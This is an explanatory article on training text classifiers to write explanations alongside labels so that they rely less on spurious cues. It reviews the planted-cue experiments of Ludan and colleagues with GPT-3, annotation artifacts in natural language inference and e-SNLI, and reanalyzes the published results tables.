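# Training Text Models to Write Explanations as a Defense Against Spurious Cues

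## Spurious cues and the ways of training on explanations

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text, using examples of one task, usually inputs paired with labels. Suppose the task is to detect offensive social media posts, and nobody has noticed that every offensive post in the training set mentions another user with an @ sign, while no inoffensive post does. The model could learn to recognize what makes a post insulting, or it could learn to check for "@", which is far simpler. Both rules give the right label on every training example, so the training loss (the error score that fine-tuning pushes down) can fall equally low under either.

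The two rules can give different answers on new posts. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, built this training set and illustrate the failure with a harmless post in which someone tells @AnonymousCookie how much they look forward to the new Planet of the Apes film. GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, marks the post as offensive after label-only fine-tuning, which trains it to output only the label. They propose explanation fine-tuning, which also trains the model to write a sentence on why the label is right. In the illustration, the model trained this way labels the post correctly, but the measured results for this cue were much weaker. Experiments on the idea date mainly from 2018 to 2024 and used models that have since been replaced. Their results differ on how often it works and on whether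 any gain comes from what the explanations say, from the extra supervision or just from the longer output.

### Planted and natural cues

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with a label in the training data but does not cause it. For example, adding a username to a friendly post does not make it offensive. In an ordinary sample of these posts, Ludan and colleagues measured a correlation of about −0.07, close to zero, between usernames and the offensive label.

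Experimenters create a planted cue by selecting or editing training examples. Ludan and colleagues select from a large pool, keeping 500 offensive posts that contain a username and 500 inoffensive posts that do not. The posts are genuine and correctly labeled, but the mixture is artificial. They plant other features the same way, including an input longer than the median, a first verb in the present tense, and a first noun in the plural. For one cue that readers cannot see, a separate model turns each input into a vector, an algorithm sorts the vectors into two clusters, and membership in one cluster serves as the cue. Planting lets the experimenters set the strength of a cue by including some counterexamples, and train a second model on the same task without the cue. The weakness of the method is realism, since a real dataset will seldom contain one feature that matches a label perfectly.

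A natural cue is one that gets into a dataset through the way the data was collected. The best-documented cases come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced SNLI, a large dataset for this task. Crowd workers read an image caption as the premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one per label. Many took shortcuts, such as using a word like "nobody" or "not" to contradict the caption, adding a purpose to write a neutral hypothesis, and dropping words or making them vaguer to write an entailed one. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of SNLI's test pairs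 correctly, while always guessing the most common label gets 34%. They suspect that the instructions caused some of these patterns. The sample entailed hypothesis described two dogs in a field as animals outdoors, and both "animal" and "outdoors" became markers of entailment.

The problem persists when language models replace the crowd workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers that read only the hypothesis again beat the baseline on datasets written by language models. They also transferred better between these datasets than to SNLI, which suggests that the language models use similar phrasing. Models trained on SNLI still learn the same cues as before. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the top features that a hypothesis-only model learned for contradiction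 were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

Natural cues are a little less clearly spurious than planted ones. A "not" in the hypothesis may be what makes it contradict the premise, and "animal" is a more general word for "dog". The spurious part is inferring the label from the word without using the premise. This also makes natural cues hard to delete. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears mostly in the other two classes, which gives the dataset a new cue.

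### Three output formats

In this literature, an explanation, which many papers call a rationale, is free text giving the reason a label is right. Ludan and colleagues print a training post that reads "@TheHout I'm not sexist, but women just shouldn't be sports announcers". Its label is "offensive" and its explanation is "This post implies that women are not competent". The explanation describes the stereotype and leaves out the username.

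Write *x* for the post, *y* for the label and *e* for the explanation. Fine-tuning lowers the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target text. A model that gives the right label a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69 (in natural logarithms); at 0.99 the loss is 0.01. The same example can then take three forms:

- Label only. The target is "Offensive", and the loss is −log p(y | x).
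- Explanation first. The target is "This post implies that women are not competent. Answer: Offensive", and the loss is −log p(e | x) − log p(y | x, e).
- Label first. The target is "Offensive because this post implies that women are not competent", and the loss is −log p(y | x) − log p(e | x, y).

By the chain rule of probability, the second and third losses are the same quantity, −log p(e, y | x), split in opposite orders. The order matters because a language model writes from left to right. In the label-first format, the model writes the label before the explanation, so cutting off the explanation would not change the answer. The label term is also identical to the label-only loss. The explanations can therefore affect the label only through training, by changing the weights that both outputs share.

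In the explanation-first format, the label can depend on the written explanation, but it doesn't have to. The post, including the "@", is still in the input when the model produces the label, and nothing in the term −log p(y | x, e) forces the model to use *e* rather than the cue. Also, *e* is written by a person during training, but on a new post the model conditions on its own explanation, which may be poor.

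The main studies put the label and explanation in different orders. Ludan and colleagues put the explanation first. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, put the label first because earlier fine-tuning work had found better performance that way. They also gave the model every training example twice, once with the explanation and once without, because training only on examples with explanations had done worse in early trials. Where the two studies disagree, the difference in format may be part of the reason.

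Length raises a further problem. The explanation's loss is a sum over all its words, and the label is usually a word or two. Ten words at a probability of 0.5 each contribute 6.9 to the loss against 0.69 for a one-word label at the same probability, so training may go mostly into the prose. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, handled this in a label-first model by weighting the two parts:

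total loss = α × (label loss) + (1 − α) × (explanation loss)

They tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.6, which gave the best accuracy on held-out data.

### One model or a pipeline of two

All three formats use a single model, which Ross and colleagues call a self-rationalization model when it writes both the label and the explanation. A pipeline instead uses two models. The first learns to write explanations, with the loss −log p(e | x), and the second learns to predict the label from the explanation, with the loss −log p(y | e). Because the second model never receives the post, a username can affect the label only by first affecting the explanation. No single-model format imposes this restriction.

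Camburu and colleagues built such a pipeline in 2018. It depends on being able to infer the label from the explanation alone. This was mostly possible with their data, where a network given only the human explanation predicted the SNLI label correctly 96.83% of the time, but it will not be possible with every dataset. For example, "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park".

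A pipeline can also let the cue in at the first step, since the first model may choose what to write by looking for "@". For example, *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) converted the annotations in the offensive-post data into sentences and gave every inoffensive post the same one: "This post does not imply anything offensive." Once a model has written "This post does not", it has settled the label. Choosing between that opening and another is nearly the same binary decision as choosing the label, so a cue can drive it just as well, whether one model writes both the explanation and the label or two models split the task.

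### Training without knowing the cue

The main advantage of explanation fine-tuning is that it does not require knowing what the spurious cue is. Ludan and colleagues divide earlier methods into those that change the model or its loss and those that change the data, and they note that both kinds often rely on prior knowledge of the cue. For example, adding training examples in which the cue points to the wrong label requires identifying the cue first. People who write explanations only describe what they think matters about each input, so the method can be used even when they could not have identified the cue, as with the embedding cluster.

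Training on explanations requires collecting them first. Camburu and colleagues used 6,325 crowd workers to explain the examples in SNLI, and 11% of the explanations followed empty templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which they sent out for rewriting. Such templates are themselves cues to the label. Ludan and colleagues needed only 1,000 training examples per dataset, and they also tried having GPT-3 write the explanations, starting from ten written by humans.

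### The datasets

The experiments draw on a small group of datasets:

- SNLI has about 570,000 premise–hypothesis pairs with three labels. e-SNLI adds a human explanation to each, for example "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Ludan and colleagues merge the neutral and contradiction labels into one.
- CREAK, from Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CREAK*, has 13,000 true or false claims about people, things and ideas, such as whether Harry Potter can teach broomstick flying. The writers also gave their reasons. Natural cues are few here: 14 words out of 13,000 lean detectably towards one label.
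- ComVE goes back to *Does It Make Sense?* (2019) and became a public competition in *SemEval-2020 Task 4* (2020). The model gets two nearly identical sentences, say one about putting on a swimsuit in hot weather and one about a snowsuit, and picks the one that makes sense.
- SBIC, the source of the offensive posts, comes from Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*. It has 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, with the stereotypes that annotators read in them. Annotators agreed on whether a post was offensive 76% of the time, so the labels are noisy.
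- CommonsenseQA, from Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, has 12,247 multiple-choice questions. A later dataset, ECQA, supplies explanations of why the right answer is right, of why the others are wrong, and a version that runs both together.
- HANS, from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, is a test set without explanations. It targets three shortcuts in natural language inference, among them the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". Each shortcut has 10,000 examples and gives the wrong label on half of them.

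### Measuring reliance on a cue

Ludan and colleagues use two measures for planted cues. The accuracy drop is the accuracy on normal test data after training with the cue, minus the accuracy after training without it. A negative number means the cue lowered accuracy. The prediction-cue correlation is the Matthews correlation between the model's predicted labels and the presence of the cue. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association.

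Take 200 test posts, of which 100 contain a username. The model outputs "offensive" for 90 of those 100 and for 10 of the other 100. The Matthews correlation multiplies the two counts that fit the cue rule, subtracts the product of the two that do not, and divides by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

(90 × 90 − 10 × 10) / √(100 × 100 × 100 × 100) = 8,000 / 10,000 = 0.80

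Now suppose that half the posts are offensive and that usernames are spread evenly over both kinds. The cue then carries no information about the label, and a model that follows it this closely scores near 50%, which is chance. Even if all 20 of its exceptions to the cue rule were correct, it would reach only 60%. If the same model scored 80% after training without the cue, a score of 50% gives an accuracy drop of −30 points.

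Each measure can mislead on its own. The accuracy drop compares a training method with its own baseline, so a method that already performs badly can look robust. A model that goes from 52% to 50% has a drop of only 2 points but is useless. For the correlation, zero is the right target only when cue and label are unrelated in the test data. Ludan and colleagues found that the embedding cluster in SBIC had a correlation of 0.378 with the true labels before they planted anything, so a perfect classifier would score about 0.38. A strongly negative correlation counts as "lower" and therefore better under their definition, but it still means that the predictions depend on the cue, in the opposite direction.

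Researchers usually can't use the first measure for natural cues, because there is no version of the dataset without the cue to train on. Instead, they collect test examples on which the cue points to the wrong label, as HANS does by design, and compare the scores of models fine-tuned on labels alone with those of models fine-tuned on explanations.

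## Why writing explanations might weaken a cue

Training on explanations can weaken a cue only if the cue is a poor predictor of what the explanations contain. If the word "nobody" in a hypothesis were enough both to guess the label and to write the right explanation, a model could lower both parts of its loss with one shortcut. Camburu and colleagues tested this on the natural cues in SNLI's hypotheses in 2018, when they released e-SNLI.

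### The hypothesis-only experiment

They trained two networks on hypotheses without the premises. Both used the same kind of encoder, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sentence word by word and updates a running state. The encoder turned each hypothesis into a list of 4,096 numbers. In one network, a small classifier picked a label from those numbers. In the other, a second LSTM wrote an explanation from them, and it received the list again at every word so that its state would not lose information about the hypothesis.

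The label network got 66 of the first 100 test examples right, close to the 67% Gururangan and colleagues reported for the whole test set. The explanation network scored 6.83 out of 100.

The fraction arises because Camburu and colleagues scored the explanations by hand and gave partial credit. An explanation of an entailment had to justify every part of the hypothesis that the premise did not already state, and it earned *k*/*n* if it gave *k* of the *n* arguments needed. For example, one premise described three young men in hoods facing a camera, and the hypothesis was that three hood-wearing people pose for a picture. Another of their models, which was given both sentences, produced an explanation that established only that young men are people, and this earned 0.33. For neutral and contradictory pairs, one correct argument earned full marks. Templates that only repeated the two sentences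 earned nothing. By the same rules, a sample of 1,000 explanations by the crowd workers scored about 90%.

Camburu and colleagues conclude that, for this architecture, getting explanations right from spurious correlations is roughly ten times harder than getting labels right. In one contradictory pair from the dataset, the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" and the explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." A network can learn which hypotheses tend to be contradictions, but the stick appears only in the premise. The collection rules encouraged explanations that draw on the premise. For entailments and contradictions, workers had to highlight at least one word of the premise and reuse at least half of the words they highlighted. Explanations collected under looser rules might be easier to guess from a cue. In the few-shot work on offensive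 posts, for example, every inoffensive post received the same sentence as its explanation.

The tenfold figure overstates the contrast, because explanations are harder to get right even with both sentences in the input. Camburu and colleagues' label-first model, which did receive the premise, got 80 of the same 100 labels right, and 34.68% of its explanations for those 80 (about 28) were correct. Without the premise, correct labels fall from 80 to 66 (83% as many) and correct explanations from about 28 to about 7 (25% as many). This comparison is fairer, and the gap is still large, but it is rough because the researchers chose the label-first model's settings for label accuracy. Two models they trained only to explain did better, with 49.8% and 64.27% of explanations correct where the label was right.

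A sample of 100 is small, but chance doesn't explain the result, since the 95% intervals are about 56 to 75 for the labels and 3 to 14 for the explanations. The age of the networks is a bigger limitation. They were LSTMs whose only pretrained part was a fixed set of word vectors. In her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) adds that she did not tune the label network, and that the explanation network kept improving on held-out text as she enlarged its decoder to 4,096 units, where she stopped for practical reasons. A large pretrained model might guess the missing premise much better, so the size of the 2018 gap is weak evidence about current models.

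Another limit is that the experiment measured how well cues predict explanations, not whether a model that learns to write explanations then stops using the cue for its labels. A larger sample or newer network would not fix this.

### The argument, step by step

When usernames appear in every offensive training post and in no inoffensive one, the label loss cannot distinguish a model that checks for "@" from one that detects insults. Adding more posts of the same kind doesn't help, because both rules give those posts the same labels. What the model learns then depends on which rule is easier to reach from its starting weights, and checking for "@" is easier.

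Explanations can break the tie between the cue and the post's meaning. The training explanation for the post about sports announcers is "This post implies that women are not competent". A username might help a model predict the opening words, but it carries no information about women or competence. A model that uses only the username will continue to incur a loss on those words unless it memorizes the example. To lower the explanation loss on new posts too, it has to extract something about what they mean.

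*CoT Information* (2025) analyzes a formal version of this step, in which learners train on chains of thought (written reasoning steps) as well as answers. In the simplest case, there is a finite set of candidate rules, one of them correct, and the learner may return any rule that matches all the training examples. When the reasoning is informative, fewer rules match both the reasoning and the answers, so the learner needs fewer examples. For instance, a wrong rule that gives the right label 95% of the time has a 0.95²⁰ chance, or about 36%, of matching 20 random examples. If it gives both the right label and the right reasoning only half the time, the chance falls to 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A rule based on a perfect cue always gives the right label, so no number of examples with labels alone can rule it out.

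The theory does not show that explanations will weaken a planted cue, for two reasons. First, its guarantee applies to new examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data, where a perfect cue makes no mistakes. Second, the candidate rules may include a hybrid that writes the explanation from the meaning of the post but picks the label from the username. Training on explanations eliminates the rule that uses only the cue, but it does not eliminate the hybrid, which matches every explanation and label in the training data. The argument therefore also requires assuming that a network that has learned to extract the post's meaning for the explanation will tend to use it for the label.

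An experiment outside text classification suggests that learning to write explanations can weaken a cue's influence. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train agents to pick the odd one out among objects in a simulated room. During training, the correct object was unique in color, shape and texture, so the agents could not tell from the reward which feature mattered. At test time, one object was unique in color, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained on rewards alone mostly chose by color, the easiest feature. Agents that also learned to output explanations mentioning only one feature, such as texture, chose by that feature more than 85% of the time.

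In that study, the explanations came from a separate output branch, so the agent's choice never depended on the written text. The training signal must have worked through the parts of the network that both outputs shared, which resembles label-first fine-tuning more than explanation-first. The setting was also easier than a real text dataset, because a program generated the explanations, and in this test they consistently named the one feature that the researchers wanted the agents to use. Crowd workers' explanations are far less regular, and a sentence about a stereotype does not name "offensiveness" as a feature in the way that "texture" names one. The agents also had no prior knowledge of language, and each condition had only three training runs.

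### Three accounts of a gain

If a model relies less on a cue after explanation fine-tuning than after label-only fine-tuning, any of three differences could be responsible, alone or together. The model has trained on text about the features that matter, it has trained on more text overall, and, in the explanation-first format, it writes more before giving the label.

On the content account, the cue weakens because of what the explanations contain. Ludan and colleagues' intuition is that producing an explanation supplies a signal that can direct the model towards "features humans find relevant". This could work in two ways. First, whether the explanation comes before or after the label, learning to predict its words changes weights that the model also uses to predict the label, as with Lampinen's agents. Second, when the explanation comes first, its text is also available to the model when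 it produces the label. If the model has already written that a post belittles women, that sentence is strong evidence for "offensive", and a username adds less.

On the extra-supervision account, the gain comes from having another training target, whether or not that target is informative. Ross and colleagues describe one version as regularization, meaning anything in training that keeps a model from fitting its examples too closely. Even explanations with little explanatory power might then reduce overfitting. Ludan and colleagues offer a looser version to explain an unexpected gain from reassigned explanations. They suggest, but do not test, that irrelevant text might "distract" the model so that it "forgets" the cue.

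The loss function gives "distraction" a more concrete meaning. Training programs commonly average the loss over all output tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In label-only fine-tuning with a one-token label, the label has all the weight. Put 30 explanation tokens beside it and the average becomes

loss = (label loss + sum of the 30 explanation losses) / 31

The label now has 1/31 of the weight in the loss, about 3%, so any pressure to connect "@" with "offensive" contributes only a small part of each update. Some optimizers, the algorithms that turn the loss into changes to the model's weights, rescale their updates, so the label's influence may not shrink by a full factor of 31, but each update still depends on the 30 other terms.

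The label's share of the loss stays small even when the label has a higher weight than each word of the explanation. Camburu and colleagues weighted the label 0.6 and each explanation word 0.4, so with a 30-word explanation the label's share is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 30), or about 5%. Ross and colleagues trained on each example twice, once without its explanation. If the loss is averaged over all tokens, the two copies together have 2 label tokens out of 32, or about 6%. Their format dilutes the label about half as much as training on the explained copy alone, which would matter if dilution is what weakens a cue.

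It is less obvious why dilution should hurt the cue more than the legitimate features, since the label loss teaches both. The most likely reason is pretraining. Before fine-tuning, a large language model already has some knowledge of what makes a post insulting, but it has not been trained on the planted link between usernames and offensiveness. Weaker training on the labels would leave it closer to that starting point. A network trained from scratch has no such knowledge, so it might well learn the easy cue first from a weak signal. If this is right, the effect should depend heavily on the model, and dilution should somewhat reduce accuracy when the training data contain no cue.

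Two results count against the strongest form of the account, that training on any additional target weakens a cue. Camburu and colleagues trained a control model to reproduce the premise and hypothesis instead of writing an explanation, then compared how useful the resulting sentence representations were on ten other tasks. The control was significantly worse than the label-only model on six tasks and better on two, while the model trained on explanations was better on four and worse on one. Lampinen and colleagues found that learning to reconstruct the input images did not teach agents the odd-one-out task, and that explanations drawn at random from other rooms gave no benefit. Neither comparison measured reliance on a cue in text. Reconstruction is also an odd substitute for an irrelevant explanation, since a model that has to reproduce a post must keep track of the username in it.

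On the longer-output account, writing an explanation weakens a cue by giving the model more computation before it writes the label. Current language models are mostly transformers, which produce each token with a fixed number of processing layers and can draw on the intermediate results from earlier tokens. Thirty extra tokens before the label therefore give the model thirty more rounds of processing. A simple cue needs little processing and the meaning of a sentence may need more, so the extra rounds could lead the model to rely more on the meaning. The content of the tokens would not matter, and a row of dots could have the same effect. This account applies only if the tokens come before the label. Ross and colleagues controlled for the length of explanations in one experiment, but their models wrote the label first, so the additional words could not have given the label any more processing.

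### Where the argument can fail

Under all three accounts, a model could write good explanations and still follow the cue, and this could happen in several ways.

The cue may determine the label, and the model may then write an explanation to fit it. Label-first models always work in this order. In Camburu and colleagues' version, the explanation network receives the label as its first word. Camburu notes in her thesis that this network cannot access the classifier's inner workings, so its explanations cannot describe how the classifier reached its answer. She separates a correct explanation, which argues validly for the true label, from a faithful one, which describes how the model actually decided. An explanation-first model can have the same problem if the username determines its opening words. Once it has written "This post implies that", it has to add something insulting, even if the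 post is harmless. The training data was also written label-first, since the crowd workers who wrote e-SNLI's explanations received the label and then justified it.

Alternatively, the label may not depend on the explanation. The model might correctly write that the post implies nothing offensive and then answer "Offensive" because of the username. In the explanation-first format, the label loss rewards using whichever source best predicts the label during training. Even e-SNLI's human explanations, which give away the label about 97% of the time, are slightly less reliable than a planted cue that always matches the label, so training slightly favors the cue when both are in the input. How often labels depend on the written explanation varies between models.

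The label and the explanation may also rely on separate features inside the network, which is the hybrid rule again. Explanation training may build a good representation of the post's meaning, as the content account requires, while the label still comes from a detector for "@". This can happen in either output order. Ignoring the explanation's text blocks one path by which explanation training could affect the label, and using separate features also blocks the other, through shared weights. Lampinen and colleagues' agents had separate output branches and still chose by the explained feature, so separate outputs do not always lead to separate features. But their branches drew on a common memory, and the agents were trained from scratch. A pretrained model that can already tell an insult from a compliment may learn to explain without changing how it picks labels.

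If the model bases its explanation on the cue, it will give a wrong label and a wrong explanation that supports it. If it chooses the label without using the explanation, or uses other features, the explanation will be right but will contradict the wrong label. In both cases, accuracy can drop as much as it does after label-only fine-tuning.

### What each account predicts

Researchers can distinguish between the three accounts by changing the explanations and checking whether the gain remains. They can reassign explanations between examples, scramble the words, put the label before the explanation, or replace the explanation with meaningless filler tokens.

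Some of these tests are confounded. Ludan and colleagues reassigned explanations only between examples with the same label, so an entailed pair in e-SNLI still received an explanation of why some other hypothesis followed from its own premise. That explanation no longer fits the particular pair but still hints at the class, so a small gain would be consistent with the content account. Scrambling keeps the relevant words. "Competent not women" still mentions women and competence, so scrambling should do less damage than reassignment if the content matters. A model learns to write a row of filler dots almost at once and then learns nothing more from them, but they would still take up 30 of the 31 positions in an averaged loss. A test of the longer-output account would have to leave the filler out of the loss.

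The predictions below follow from the reasoning above, for each account taken alone. "Gain" means less reliance on the cue than after label-only fine-tuning.

| Change | Content account | Extra-supervision account | Longer-output account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassigned explanations | Little or no gain, and possibly harm | Most of the gain remains | The gain remains |
| Scrambled explanations | Part of the gain remains, because the relevant words are still there | Most of the gain remains | The gain remains |
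| Label-first order | A smaller gain, through shared weights only | The gain remains | No gain |
| Meaningless filler tokens before the label | No gain | Little gain, and only if the filler counts in an averaged loss | The gain remains |

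## Experiments with planted cues

Ludan and colleagues ran the main experiment on planted cues in 2023. They fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-3, with and without human explanations, on training sets in which a cue always indicated the label. On two of the four datasets, learning to write explanations made the largest version, Davinci, far less dependent on the cues. On the other two, it helped little or not at all. Some of the published averages don't match the individual results they summarize.

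### How the experiment works

In each task, one of the two labels counts as positive: "true" for CREAK's claims, "entails" for e-SNLI, "sentence 1" for ComVE and "offensive" for SBIC. As with the usernames, Ludan and colleagues plant each cue by keeping 500 positive examples that have it and 500 negative examples that lack it. With the length cue in SBIC, for example, every offensive training post is longer than the median and every inoffensive one is shorter.

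They also draw 1,000 ordinary training examples for a baseline and 500 ordinary examples for the test set, half with each label. For each dataset, they train two baseline models, one on labels only and one to write an explanation before the label, and another such pair for every cue. They test all of these models on the 500 ordinary examples.

Four cues apply to every dataset: length, present tense, plural noun and embedding cluster. A fifth differs by dataset and imitates something that could plausibly get into real data:

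- In SBIC, the post contains an "@".
- In e-SNLI, the premise contains a word such as "woman" or "girl".
- In CREAK, the claim has above-median perplexity, meaning that GPT-2, an older language model, is worse than usual at predicting its words.
- In ComVE, the first word that differs between the two sentences is a noun.

### Results for the largest model

Davinci has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Each cell below gives Davinci's result after label-only fine-tuning, then after explanation fine-tuning. The first six rows show percent accuracy on the ordinary test set. The last two rows give the published averages, which leave out the dataset-specific cues.

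| Training data | e-SNLI | CREAK | SBIC | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted cue | 91.6 / 89.2 | 84.2 / 85.0 | 79.0 / 75.0 | 97.0 / 95.6 |
| Length | 69.8 / 76.2 | 60.4 / 80.2 | 50.4 / 53.4 | 91.4 / 89.4 |
| Present tense | 76.0 / 86.6 | 74.6 / 80.2 | 78.6 / 77.4 | 93.6 / 93.0 |
| Embedding cluster | 70.6 / 89.2 | 69.2 / 78.6 | 70.6 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 89.8 |
| Plural noun | 69.0 / 85.4 | 72.2 / 77.2 | 74.0 / 80.6 | 96.8 / 94.6 |
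| Dataset-specific cue | 55.8 / 86.6 | 80.5 / 79.0 | 42.6 / 38.3 | 93.6 / 90.4 |
| Average accuracy drop | −20.3 / −4.9 | −15.1 / −6.0 | −11.2 / −4.7 | −5.1 / −3.9 |
| Average prediction-cue correlation | 0.494 / 0.179 | 0.540 / 0.232 | 0.363 / 0.161 | 0.140 / 0.095 |

When the training data contained one of the four shared cues, the model that wrote explanations was more accurate in 12 of 16 comparisons. It was more accurate in all eight on CREAK and e-SNLI, often by a wide margin. With the embedding cluster planted in e-SNLI, it scored 89.2%, the same as with no planted cue.

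Explanations reduced the average accuracy drop by 1.2 points on ComVE, 9.1 on CREAK, 15.4 on e-SNLI and 6.5 on SBIC. Ludan and colleagues give 11.3 for CREAK once in the text, but 9.1 in the abstract and table. The higher figure is based on an average drop of 3.8 points for the explanation model, but the four CREAK cells in the table average 6.0, so 9.1 is correct. The same error seems to have raised their overall accuracy gain, which they report as 6.9 points, while the average of the cells is 6.3.

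Part of these reductions comes from the explanation models' weaker baselines. On e-SNLI, 13.0 of the 15.4 points come from better accuracy with the cue. On SBIC, only 2.5 of the 6.5 points do, and the other 4.0 come from the weaker baseline. On ComVE, accuracy with the cue was 0.2 points lower with explanations, so the whole reduction comes from the weaker baseline.

Ludan and colleagues argue that explanations help most when label-only fine-tuning makes the model depend on the cue. The correlation between the label-only model's predictions and the cue averaged 0.470 where explanations raised accuracy and 0.128 where they lowered it. This fits the ComVE results, where Davinci mostly ignored the cues, leaving little for explanations to correct. Training on explanations lowered accuracy there, perhaps because each weight update had to improve the explanation as well as the label.

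SBIC doesn't fit this pattern. After label-only fine-tuning on the length cue, Davinci's predictions had a correlation of 0.770 with length. Fine-tuning with explanations lowered this only to 0.670, and accuracy stayed close to chance. Predictions correlated even more strongly with the username cue, at 0.991 after label-only fine-tuning and 0.915 with explanations. With this cue, both models had accuracy below 50%, and the one that wrote explanations did worse.

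Ludan and colleagues suggest that the username cue is unusually easy to learn because the model only has to notice one symbol. This may be true, but it doesn't account for the length cue. Another possible reason is that SBIC's inoffensive posts share one stock explanation, which a model can learn to produce from a cue as easily as it learns the label. Explanations in CREAK and e-SNLI depend more on the particular claim or pair of sentences. Ludan and colleagues did not test this possibility.

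Two of the cues also correlate with the label in ordinary SBIC data, so a model that followed either one completely would not score 50% on the ordinary test. Offensive posts tend to be shorter than inoffensive ones (a correlation of −0.226 between length and the offensive label). The planted length rule reverses this pattern, so a model that followed it would score about 39%. The embedding cluster has a correlation of 0.378 with the label, so following it would give roughly 69%. Davinci's scores of 70.6% and 71.8% are therefore little evidence that it had learned the task.

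The other main result is that explanations cut the average prediction-cue correlation from 0.384 to 0.167, but the lower figure depends on an inconsistent entry for SBIC. The four SBIC correlations for the explanation model are 0.670, 0.166, 0.363 and −0.050. They average 0.287, but the published average is 0.161. That average is correct only if the length entry is 0.166 instead of 0.670, and 0.166 is the value Ludan and colleagues print for the same setting in an appendix. If 0.670 is correct, as the near-chance accuracy suggests, the overall average is about 0.20, which is still a drop of about half.

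### How strong the cue has to be

Ludan and colleagues also varied the cue's strength, but only for the embedding cluster cue on e-SNLI. They weakened the cue by adding positive examples without it and negative examples with it. If these counterexamples are split evenly between the labels, a training set of 1,000 with a cue-label correlation of 0.9 contains 50 of them. For two training set sizes, the table lists accuracy after label-only fine-tuning first, then accuracy after explanation fine-tuning.

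| Cue-label correlation | Counterexamples per 1,000 | 1,000 training examples | 4,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 91.4 / 86.8 | 94.4 / 89.8 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 85.8 / 82.8 | 90.8 / 90.6 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 84.2 / 87.0 | 88.4 / 89.8 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 81.0 / 86.8 | 83.2 / 91.0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 61.4 / 79.8 | 58.8 / 87.6 |

Explanations begin to help at a correlation of about 0.8. Below that, label-only fine-tuning does as well or better. Most of the benefit appears when the cue is perfect. The label-only model trained on 1,000 examples loses almost 20 points between correlations of 0.9 and 1.0, compared with about 10 between 0.2 and 0.9.

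In the same table, label-only fine-tuning with 50 counterexamples in 1,000 examples reaches 81.0%, while explanation fine-tuning with 1,000 explanations and no counterexamples reaches 79.8%. Ludan and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it shows that in this setting a few counterexamples protected the model about as well as an explanation for every example. Counterexamples may also be cheaper, since a dataset collected from varied sources will often contain some by accident. The case for explanations is therefore strongest when a cue is so consistent that the training data contains almost no exceptions. This conclusion rests on one dataset and one cue, and at 4,000 examples explanations had a small advantage (87.6% against 83.2%).

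More training data made label-only fine-tuning worse when the cue perfectly predicted the label. Ludan and colleagues repeated the present-tense and length experiments with 4,000 training examples on ComVE and SBIC, the datasets where explanations had helped least. On ComVE with the present-tense cue, the label-only model fell from 93.6% to 81.6%, while the explanation model reached 94.8%. On SBIC with the same cue, the label-only model fell from 78.6% to 65.4%, while the explanation model stayed at about 77%. Averaged over the four combinations of dataset and cue, explanation models went from about 1 point worse than label-only models to 8.4 points better.

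That comparison also changes the training schedule. To save money, Ludan and colleagues trained on the 4,000 examples for one pass at a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), instead of the four passes at the default rate used with 1,000 examples. Both schedules show the model 4,000 examples in total, so either the variety of the examples or the learning rate could have strengthened the cue's effect. The SBIC length results are also 50.4% and 53.4% at both sizes, which looks like a copying error. Even so, the original 1,000-example experiment may understate what explanations can do on larger training sets with a perfect cue.

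### Smaller models

Ludan and colleagues repeated the main experiment on three smaller versions of GPT-3. The figures below are averaged over the four datasets, and those with a cue are also averaged over the four shared cues. The two accuracy columns are computed from the individual results.

| Model | Parameters | Change in accuracy from explanations, no cue | Accuracy with a cue, label-only / explanation | Prediction-cue correlation, label-only / explanation |
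|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2.7 billion | −13.2 | 56.0 / 57.8 | 0.728 / 0.606 |
| Babbage | 6.7 billion | −6.35 | 58.7 / 63.8 | 0.677 / 0.507 |
| Curie | 13 billion | −5.1 | 64.6 / 73.0 | 0.564 / 0.326 |
| Davinci | 175 billion | −1.75 | 75.2 / 81.5 | 0.384 / 0.167 |

When there was no cue, explanations lowered the accuracy of the smallest model, Ada, by 13.2 points and that of the largest by only 1.75. Ludan and colleagues attribute this to smaller models having difficulty writing good explanations. This is plausible, because the model writes its explanation before the label, so a bad explanation can lead it to the wrong label. Ada's largest loss was on ComVE, where its accuracy fell from 79.2% to 52.4%, barely better than guessing.

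The two smallest models also gained less when there was a cue. The trend with model size is less regular than Ludan and colleagues describe, though. They write that Davinci gained the most and that Curie achieved 95% of its gain, but in their tables Curie gained 8.4 points and Davinci 6.3. One reason may be that Davinci was less susceptible to the cues to begin with, so explanations had less to correct.

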